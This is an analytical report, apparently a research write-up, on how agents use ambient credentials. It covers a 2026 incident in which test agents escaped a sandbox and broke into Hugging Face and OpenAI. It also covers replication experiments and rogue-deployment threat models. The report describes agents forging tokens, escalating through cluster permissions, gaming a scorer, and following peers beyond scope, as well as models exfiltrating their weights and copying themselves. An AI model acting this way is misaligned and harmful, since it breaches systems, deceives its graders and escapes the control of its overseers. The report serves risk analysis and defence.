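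Once the agents could run code there, they could collect two kinds of credentials without exploiting another flaw. The cloud's metadata service issued temporary credentials for the node, the machine that hosts the pod, and the worker's service account token was also accessible.

The agent leading the attack used the service account token to read a stored secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. A program that processes datasets has no obvious need to read that secret, so the permission was probably excess authority. The secret let the agent list about 54 Kubernetes destinations and gave it an administrator's view of one cluster, although it could not make changes there.

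Another agent used a worker's Kubernetes permissions to enter a more privileged pod and take full control of the node running it. By early on July 12, agents were creating their own pods in other connected clusters. They had gone from running code in a single worker to having administrative access to several clusters in under 13 hours.

The agents also collected passwords and keys for Hugging Face's databases, internal messaging, code repositories and private network, along with dozens of keys for other companies' services. They used the private network key to connect the Modal container to Hugging Face's internal network, which got them past a barrier around the source code. They downloaded four private repositories. They forged a token with signing material from the production systems and used it to take the 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. They also proposed a change to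 one private repository, but nobody merged it.

| Credential | How the agents got it | What it allowed | Flaw they needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Artifactory credential | OpenAI gave it to the agents by design | Fetching packages and storing files that other agents could read | None |
| 14 Hugging Face user tokens | Someone had exposed them in a public dataset | Publishing datasets from those users' accounts | A flaw in Artifactory, to reach the internet |
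| Production credentials in environment variables | A Hugging Face server returned them | Reading some private data | A flaw in how the server read files |
| Temporary node credentials | The metadata service issued them | Reading details of the node and its pod | A flaw that let the agents run code on a worker |
| Worker's service account token | It was available on the worker | Reading the secret for the cluster access tool | The same flaw |
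| Cluster, network and signing secrets | The agents took them from compromised systems | Viewing a cluster as an administrator, joining the private network, forging tokens | None reported beyond the earlier ones |

The agents needed one software flaw to leave OpenAI's sandbox and another to make Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets or run the agents' code, so ambient credentials alone would not have been enough to get them into Hugging Face. The credentials mattered more once the agents were inside. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise concludes that the agents relied mainly on exposed service credentials after they could execute code.

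Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents between July 9 and July 13, according to a company timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Most of those actions failed, Fortune (2026) reported, but the failures did not stop the intrusion. In Hugging Face's assessment, language model agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster.

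### Two identities on the same kind of worker

One GPT-5.6 agent reproduced the code-execution flaw and obtained temporary node credentials on another worker. Those credentials let it read information about that node and its pod, but Kubernetes denied its requests to list more of the cluster or read stored secrets.

The agent leading the attack had also started from a compromised worker, but it went much further, most likely because it used a different identity. The node's credentials could do little outside the node, while the service account could read a secret that gave access to another system. OpenAI does not say whether the GPT-5.6 agent also tried the service account token, so this difference is not good evidence that GPT-5.6 was more restrained or less capable than the research model.

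The intrusion is better evidence about permissions, because a narrow role stopped an agent that had already broken in and was still requesting more access. But a narrow role does not protect a cluster from an agent that can use a more powerful identity on the same worker.

Another GPT-5.6 agent used a production credential it found on the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. An agent whose own credentials were too weak could use any that the others had posted, so denying one agent access did little to limit the group.

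### The break-in at OpenAI

The agents also attacked OpenAI itself. OpenAI treats this as a separate chain of events that did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion.

On July 9, agents replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory with their own version in an attempt to get their assigned target to run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it. On July 13, the agents exploited another flaw in Artifactory, stole the key it used to sign tokens, and made themselves administrators.

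The most serious access came on July 19, when agents took tokens from files on a compromised machine and used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stored them. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Later that day, agents used a recently published Linux flaw to escape from a container and take over its host machine, and they gained full administrative control of the cluster.

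As at Hugging Face, software flaws put the agents where they could collect stored credentials. The agents were also still working on the test, and at 17:34 UTC one of them captured a flag by exploiting its target program. Three minutes later, OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs.

### What the agents were after

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test. OpenAI took the same view in its first statement, describing models "hyperfocused on finding a solution".

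Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded otherwise. Within hours of the main board's first message, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. They therefore wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and hoped Hugging Face held records that would help.

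The agents had guessed wrong. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained their flags, so they could have received the same scores without the intrusion by submitting the flags they already had.

Wijk and colleagues compared the motives by having AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several motives.

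| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or other agents' records were the main motive for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want another agent's transcript for the answer in it or for what it revealed about scoring. Hugging Face worked from records of actions, in which the two searches would look much the same. The investigators' account is probably more accurate because they had the agents' reasoning, but the agents clearly wanted solutions too.

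The third row of the table is the most relevant to unsanctioned resources because it shows that two-thirds of these agents were interested in infrastructure or credentials in general. OpenAI similarly found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were gathering access and credentials that might help the group. These agents were still trying to pass a test, but collecting credentials because they may be useful later goes well beyond looking up an answer.

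### Impossible tasks and what training rewarded

OpenAI's clearest evidence about the cause is which tasks the agents discussed on the board. For 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task.

Tasks that OpenAI's models had failed to solve may still be possible. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. That is more than the share of tasks the models had failed to solve. Both figures could be right if the models sometimes captured a flag by another route, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted.

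OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the board. This fits its view that persistence led agents to take greater risks, but agents that work longer also have more chances to come across the board.

The research model may have learned some of this behaviour in training. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure became more common as the run went on. In one example, an agent had to set a social media post's update time to a particular value, but the interface didn't allow it. The agent gained full control of the machine, changed the time directly, and was rewarded for doing so. Serious cases of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data between agents, also rose sharply.

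A rising rate does not prove that the rewards caused the behaviour, because a model would also get better at finding things to probe as it became more capable. OpenAI has not reported training a comparable model without the flawed tasks. Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed training environments included a comparison, and its result makes OpenAI's explanation more believable.

Agents also influenced one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. One acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

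### How long it took to notice

OpenAI had several chances to catch this earlier. Around late May, an internal team saw an agent using the first message board and saw agents reaching the internet. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI fixed the problems it knew about and resumed testing two days later. It says the leaders responsible for the response did not know at the time how significant the agents' communication was.

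Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose model was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected.

OpenAI began to uncover the intrusion on July 19, after an alert about unusual use of identities connected with Artifactory. That was eleven and a half days after agents had regained internet access. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, which suggested both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI believes the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its staff more than a day before the breach.

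Hugging Face was faster, and the last agent action it recovered came about 46 hours after the first command ran on one of its workers. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company credits a detection system that uses language models to sort security alerts. When it tried to study the attack with commercial models, their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack material, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines.

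The biggest drop in activity came at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, when a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. Neither company's defences explain the drop. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut the agents down, but do not know what it was. The damage therefore does not reliably show how far the agents would have got if they had all kept running.

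### The case that this was only a failed sandbox

A sceptic could say that OpenAI asked its models to hack, removed their safeguards, set some of them impossible tasks and gave them a vulnerable store to work with, so the intrusion was a containment failure that reveals little about agents in ordinary use. The SANS Internet Storm Center comes close to this view. It considers the operator's speed and autonomy new, but not its methods, and recommends the usual remedies of isolation, least privilege and short-lived credentials.

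OpenAI's later experiments partly support the sceptic. In preliminary tests, the company ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for Codex, its coding product. The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. Agents in normal use may therefore be much less dangerous than those in the earlier test.

That reduction is less reassuring when many agents can share what they find. One agent found the 14 tokens and was also the first to extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of others then built on its work. If only seven agents had been willing to attack instead of 700, one of them might still have made those discoveries, though it would have had far less help afterwards.

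Unlike in Anthropic's testing incidents, the agents had no direct internet connection and got out through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the store's developer had known about. OpenAI could have isolated the agents better, but the agents still had to defeat the existing isolation.

The attack on Hugging Face went against the test's instructions, which told each agent to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail. Wijk and colleagues checked a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of the task. Many agents wrote that it was out of scope, but this rarely changed what they did. At least one refused to take part, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

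The agents showed some restraint. One proposed emailing a researcher from a compromised account to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when another objected that this would be social engineering. According to Fortune, every destructive request the agent sent to Hugging Face's cloud was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications of the attack. (Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Sceptics are right that better containment would probably have prevented it. But OpenAI's sandbox choices do not explain how the agents got so far into Hugging Face, which was running a defended production service and had not agreed to any test.

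### Weights and lasting independence

The agents took private test material, source code, credentials and some database records. None of these accounts reports that the agents copied model weights, tried to run a copy of themselves elsewhere, or rented machines. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts.

The agents gained unsanctioned computing power in the Modal container and on Hugging Face's workers. According to the published accounts, they used it to relay requests, run commands and look for more access. The accounts do not mention any attempt to run a language model there.

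Some of the agents' access could have outlasted the test, though no source describes a plan to keep operating after it. They obtained access tokens valid for a year in OpenAI's Artifactory and installed a program on Hugging Face's workers that kept checking for new instructions. When Hugging Face revoked its credentials on July 13, one of the remaining agents reported to the board that a token no longer worked, and another attributed the failure to an overloaded service and decided to wait.

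The agents also took surprisingly little care to keep themselves running. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results might help others fool the scorer. One agreed with a very large part of its budget left. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and more time. This behaviour would be odd in agents trying to survive, though a group can preserve its work even when individual agents stop running.

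The agents worked together for days without human knowledge, which fits much of what METR means by a rogue deployment. But they did this on OpenAI's computers and stopped when OpenAI shut them down.

The evidence that the agents sought nothing more is better for some dates than for others. Wijk and colleagues covered the attack on Hugging Face but not events after July 13. They did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The only detailed account of July 19, when the agents had their widest access to OpenAI's systems, comes from OpenAI.

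## What autonomous replication tests show about credentials

OpenAI's agents apparently did not try to run copies of themselves in July 2026, but evaluators have been testing since 2023 whether agents could. Autonomous replication means that an AI system obtains resources and runs copies of itself on them without human help. In simplified tests, recent models can complete the whole process in one run. The tests are much weaker evidence about how an agent would get the access it needs, because the evaluators usually provided access at the start or left a password where the agent would look.

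### Four stages and the authority each one needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a set of replication tests called RepliBench. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the tests cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining compute, installing a working copy on that compute, and keeping the copy running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a copy strictly, requiring the agent to deploy a complete replica of itself on other machines, including its weights, application code and software environment.

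| Stage | What the agent needs | How an ambient credential could help |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Its own weights, or those of a model anyone can download | A role may have permission to read the storage that holds private weights; public weights need no credential |
| Obtaining compute | A suitable machine, which it can buy, start or take over | A role may have permission to start machines on the company's account |
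| Installing a working copy | Enough memory, software to run the model, and the agent's own program | Very little, except perhaps access to internal software packages |
| Keeping it running | A machine that nobody shuts down | The machine's identity keeps supplying new tokens |

An agent can also copy itself in a looser sense by starting a second agent that calls a hosted model. This requires an API key for the model and an ordinary machine, but no weights or GPUs.

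### METR's 2023 tests

The earliest of these tests came from METR, then called ARC Evals. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks to study what they called autonomous replication and adaptation, an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with unfamiliar problems. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

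The researchers supplied some of the agents' accounts, so the tasks that used them did not test whether an agent could open an account itself. Two of the tasks concerned the looser kind of copy. In one, the agent had to write a new agent that used OpenAI's hosted models, and in the other, a script that would start the agent again whenever its machine restarted. An agent that passed both would have had a durable copy of its program, but the copy would have needed someone's OpenAI key to work.

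Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that METR tested the necessary abilities separately and never asked an agent to carry out the whole replication process. The scores from those tests are now of historical interest because today's models are far more capable, but the practice of testing each part separately lasted longer.

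### RepliBench and the identity check

RepliBench has 20 evaluations, and two of the tasks that AISI describes are directly relevant to credentials. In one, the agent has to pass a know-your-customer check, which financial services use to verify identity before opening an account. In the other, it has to buy compute from a cloud provider. An agent with no useful credentials would meet these obstacles first.

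AISI reported scores for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The models did best at obtaining compute and money, and worse at installing a copy of themselves and keeping access to the machine. Easy identity checks may explain the better results. AISI describes the tasks as simplified versions of the real actions, and a simplified identity check may be much easier to pass than a bank's. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so its report does not list which accounts or means of payment each task supplied.

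Another published score shows how much the counting method matters. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) cite a result in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task groups. That score is "pass@10", the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds about 6.7% of the time would score 50%.

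In December 2025, AISI judged that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence undetected. That judgement covered models released up to October 2025, and later tests have had models attempt the steps in sequence.

### Tests that begin with access to a cluster

Pan and colleagues gave the agent direct access to a target machine, so it did not have to obtain compute itself. Air and colleagues report that in this experiment, Qwen2.5-32B made a working copy of itself in 70% of attempts. The result showed that a fairly small open-weight model could already install a copy of itself in early 2025.

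Other tests gave the agent a whole Kubernetes cluster, which is closer to what an agent with ambient authority has. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate when given cluster access and put under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes two such scenarios. In one, the agent has to keep a service available as demand changes. In the other, an automated process periodically shrinks the agent's services to reclaim resources, and the researchers watch whether the agent responds by making copies.

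These agents did not need to steal a password or pay anyone, because their permission to run the service also let them run more copies of it. This also makes the results hard to interpret. Administrators routinely start extra copies of a busy service, and an agent that restores a service after something shrinks it may believe it is doing what its employer wants. The evidence would be stronger if an agent made copies after someone had set a quota or told it not to, and the framework lists disregard for such limits as a particular concern.

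### Breaking into a server and installing a copy

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published the first demonstration, to their knowledge, of a model breaking into a machine and then copying itself there in full. The agent started on one GPU server and received a single prompt telling it to break into a second server, find login credentials and install a copy of itself. The second server ran a web application with one common, easily exploited flaw.

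The researchers tracked eight milestones: finding the application, obtaining its credentials, logging in, gaining administrator control, finding the model's files, copying them, starting the model and getting an answer from it. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, which their developers keep private, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The percentages below exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

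| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 9 | 0 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs. Some models often refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, which lowered its success rate over all runs to 7%. Its refusals were inconsistent and depended partly on how the prompt described the task.

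Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, took control of the server every time but then usually failed to copy the weights. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, copied them in all 35 runs in which it had control, and 29 of those runs ended with a working copy. AISI also found in its 2025 tests that installation was harder than obtaining compute. By early 2026, installation was no longer much of an obstacle for the best model in this test.

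Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. In the main version, they saved the state of a server that Qwen3.5-122B had set up and restarted the test from there against a new target. The second step succeeded in 9% of runs without a refusal, and the third in 6%. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B went from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. One complete chain shows that this can happen but not how often, and the researchers did not report a success rate for that setup.

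The researchers acknowledged that the targets were easy. The servers had no web application firewall, no limits on repeated requests and no intrusion detection. Each stored its own login credentials inside the application, which real web applications rarely do. The prompt named the target, and every target had suitable GPUs and enough disk space. The researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding GPU servers that an agent can reach and break into.

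The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent can use a credential to install itself, but not that it would find one. It did not test payment or identity checks. An agent whose role lets it start a GPU machine would not need to break into anything, and would begin roughly where the first four milestones end.

Getting the weights was not much of an obstacle either. In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent chose on its own to download Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. Bandwidth limits around a laboratory cannot stop this kind of replication, because the weights are available for anyone to download.

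Air and colleagues put the rental price of the single chip that runs Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour. The DN42 agent's $6,531 would have rented that chip for four and a half to nine months, or the hardware for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for a few days. The smaller model is weaker, but it still completed the chain across three continents.

### Copies on household devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested small models on cheap internet-connected devices for Anthropic. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face had used to study the July intrusion, completed the whole process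 in simplified tests, as did stronger models. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

On such a device, the agent does not have to pay or prove its identity, and there is no cloud account for anyone to close. The copies might spread slowly, though, doubling in number over days.

Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reported that the tests had removed some security steps. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarizes a more fundamental objection, that the experiments did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. In that setup, shutting down the machine that runs the controlling model stops the spread. The objection applies less to Air and colleagues' chain, in which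 each server ran the model that attacked the next one.

### The December 2026 network test

Replication tests use easy targets, so they don't show whether an agent could gain access to a well-defended network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on December 1, 2026, reports a relevant result from Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

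| OpenAI model | Runs that compromised the network | Median time | Median cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. This was rapid progress, since a model had first completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

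The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

In September 2026, before Zero Energy, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Zero Energy found no such limits. The results may differ because the targets were different, or because of AISI's setup error. Irregular also scored the model at 52% on evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so by that measure the newer model was hardly better at hiding, although it was better at breaking in. The ability to evade detection cannot be tested on a network without defenders.

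Zero Energy tests only one part of replication, obtaining compute, and only by taking over someone else's machines. The models did not have to obtain weights, install a copy or keep one running. GPT-6.2 Astra would have had to take its weights from OpenAI before it could copy itself onto the network, though it might have been able to install an open-weight model there, as Opus 4.6 did on Air and colleagues' servers. Neither test combined replication with a defended network.

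### Why stage scores do not give a real-world probability

An agent's chance of completing all four stages could be much higher or much lower than the product of its scores on each one. If an agent succeeds half the time at each stage, in tests that supply whatever credentials the stage requires, that product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%.

The correct formula multiplies the chance of completing the first stage by the chance of completing the second *given that the agent completed the first*, and so on. A test that starts every stage afresh does not measure those conditional chances. For example, an agent might pass the compute stage by renting a cheap machine, then fail to install a copy because the machine has too little memory. Air and colleagues' results avoid this problem because each step in a run started from whatever the previous step had produced.

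An agent's success at all four stages can also depend on the same features of its environment, such as how well it is secured. Suppose an agent succeeds at each stage 90% of the time in the half of environments that are badly secured, and 10% of the time in the half that are well secured. Its average success rate at each stage is 50%, and multiplying the four averages gives about a 6% chance of completing all four stages. But its chance is about 66% in badly secured environments and 0.01% in well-secured ones, which averages to 33%, more than five times as high.

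| Assumption about the same agent | Chance of completing every stage |
|---|---|
| Four independent stages at 50% each | 6% |
| Half the environments easy, half hard | 33% |
| Independent stages, with ten independent attempts | 48% |
| A role that can start GPU machines makes compute certain | 12.5% |
| A model key also replaces the weights | 25% |
| A usable account exists in only one environment in twenty | 0.3% |

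An agent that fails can often try again, as can its copies. If attempts were independent, ten would raise a 6% chance of success to 48%, and a thousand would make success almost certain. Real attempts are not independent. If half the environments are hard, a thousand attempts in one randomly chosen environment succeed only about 55% of the time, because most repeated attempts in a hard environment are wasted. Failed attempts may also alert defenders. But agents that share what they learn, as OpenAI's did in July, may succeed more often than calculated.

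Ambient credentials remove stages from the calculation. A company with a cloud account has already given its payment details and passed the provider's checks. If the agent's role can start GPU machines, its score on a simulated identity check no longer matters, but quotas and chip supply do. If the agent also has a key to a hosted model and makes the looser kind of copy, it does not need the model's weights. Two stages remain, and the chance of success rises to 25%, although the copy depends on credentials that someone else can revoke.

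The last row shows the opposite error, because the tests supplied the credentials and the 6% applies only where an agent has equivalent ones. If that is true in one environment in twenty, and the agent cannot get credentials any other way, the chance across all environments is 0.3%. Nobody has published a count of how many agents run with a role that can start suitable machines. That number depends far more on how companies set permissions than on how capable the models are.

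Even the owner of an environment may not know which credentials an agent could obtain there. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for misconfigurations in a staging version of their own research platform. They found and fixed one in their cloud that nobody had noticed and that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. People directed the search, so it is not evidence that an agent would look for such a flaw unprompted. But it does mean that an estimate of the credentials an agent could obtain may be too low if it is based only on the permissions an administrator intended to grant.

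None of these figures includes the chance that an agent would try to replicate. As of December 2025, AISI had seen no model attempt to do so spontaneously. Most attempts on record followed an instruction or a scenario designed to encourage them. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. These results are weak evidence of how often an agent assigned to summarize logs would try the same thing.

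### Laboratory thresholds for replication

Leading laboratories have publicly committed to test their models for certain dangerous abilities and to add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. Those abilities used to include autonomous replication. An early version of Anthropic's tests, quoted by Pan and colleagues, assessed whether a model could make "meaningful progress" towards accumulating resources, exploiting software flaws, deceiving people and surviving without human intervention to stop it.

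Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since given replication less weight, according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. In 2024, version 2.0 made this ability a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and in 2026 version 3.0 removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2025, moved replication from the abilities that OpenAI tracks to a research category, so a high score no longer delays a release.

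Other thresholds partly overlap with those for autonomous replication. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI said its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have reached that level. A model that can do this can probably obtain compute by breaking into systems, so a laboratory that responds with strong safeguards also reduces the risk of replication.

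A threshold for hacking ability can miss replication through ambient credentials. An agent whose role permits it to start machines can do so without an unknown vulnerability or a new kind of attack. Many models well below the Critical level could do this, including the one that ran up the DN42 bill.

Checks on a model's behaviour are more relevant to ambient credentials than checks on its hacking ability. OpenAI says in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that it monitors complete sessions, including the model's written reasoning, and requires the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally. Those measures could catch an agent that starts machines for a purpose nobody approved. But they apply only where OpenAI runs them, and a customer who gives an agent a broad cloud role decides separately what that agent can start.

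## Could ambient credentials sustain a rogue deployment?

An agent whose cloud role lets it start machines can gain computing power that nobody approved, but extra machines alone do not make a rogue deployment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines one as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". The DN42 case does not meet this definition because the operator had launched the agent and knew it was at work. The $6,531 bill came from overspending on a task. The rented machines ran a network scanner and no agents, so they would not have become a rogue deployment even if they had stayed on for a year.

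### On the developer's machines or elsewhere

An internal rogue deployment runs on the developer's own machines, among agents that staff have approved. The rogue agents do not need to steal the model's weights, because the developer already runs the model there. An external rogue deployment runs on machines outside the developer's control, which the rogue agents may have rented, hijacked or started under another company's cloud role.

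| Case | Do the responsible people know the agents are running? | Where the agents run | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent overspends, as on DN42 | Yes | Where its operator started it | The operator stops the agent and its machines |
| An agent oversteps, as at PocketOS | Yes | Where its operator started it | The task ends or the operator steps in |
| Internal rogue deployment | No, or they have not agreed to it | The developer's machines | The developer finds the agents and shuts them down |
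| External rogue deployment | No, or they have not agreed to it | Machines the developer does not control | The owners or providers of all those machines act |

An external rogue deployment is much harder to reverse if the agents take the model's weights. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that this removes the model from the developer's control entirely.

An internal deployment could also become an external one. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which looks for public signs of lost control, describes a hypothetical agent that spends several weeks making ordinary-looking requests for more computing power at its laboratory, then uses compromised credentials to copy its weights to an outside cloud. The scenario assumes that an update to the agent's training has given it a drive to preserve itself.

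### What METR found inside four companies

METR's report, published in May 2026, covers only the internal form. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited written reasoning, along with private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR sorted the evidence into means (what agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt a rogue deployment) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let an attempt succeed).

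METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes an assessment of agents' capabilities that drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

On motive, METR reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Its examples of overstepping include acquiring or using resources an agent was not meant to have. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial demonstrations of misalignment, to which it gave little weight.

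The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The companies' monitoring had caught many harmful behaviours, but it varied in quality and could fail. The most advanced models still needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so METR thought monitoring this reasoning would probably work.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

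The companies could redact private information or withdraw without a public announcement, but they had no right to approve the final report. METR also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim if the claim was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. No company would have wanted a finding that agents could start a rogue deployment, so these conditions are unlikely to have exaggerated it. They are more of a reason for caution about the report's reassuring findings.

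The age of the models METR assessed is a bigger reason, because they are now at least nine months old and METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. METR tentatively planned a second round of assessments for late 2026.

METR's other work since then does not fill the gap. Its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerned AI systems speeding up AI research. In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A shorter review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's report, so it involved no new tests of agents.

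The main reference for the external form is METR's 2024 rogue replication threat model. It describes agents that nobody controls obtaining computing power, copying themselves, and building a population large and resilient enough to survive shutdown attempts. An ambient credential might supply the first machines, but such a population would need many more than one company's account is likely to provide.

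### An argument in five premises

The case that ambient credentials could sustain a rogue deployment needs five things to be true of the same agent.

| Premise | Internal form | External form |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach excess authority | Well supported | True in some companies' clouds, but nobody knows how many |
| It uses that authority | Well supported for finishing a task, poorly for anything longer | Little evidence outside tests that asked for or encouraged it |
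| The authority covers resources that can run or reach a model | Well supported on a small scale | Depends on the role; the agent's own weights are usually out of reach |
| Those resources outlast the task | Plausible | Plausible while somebody else pays |
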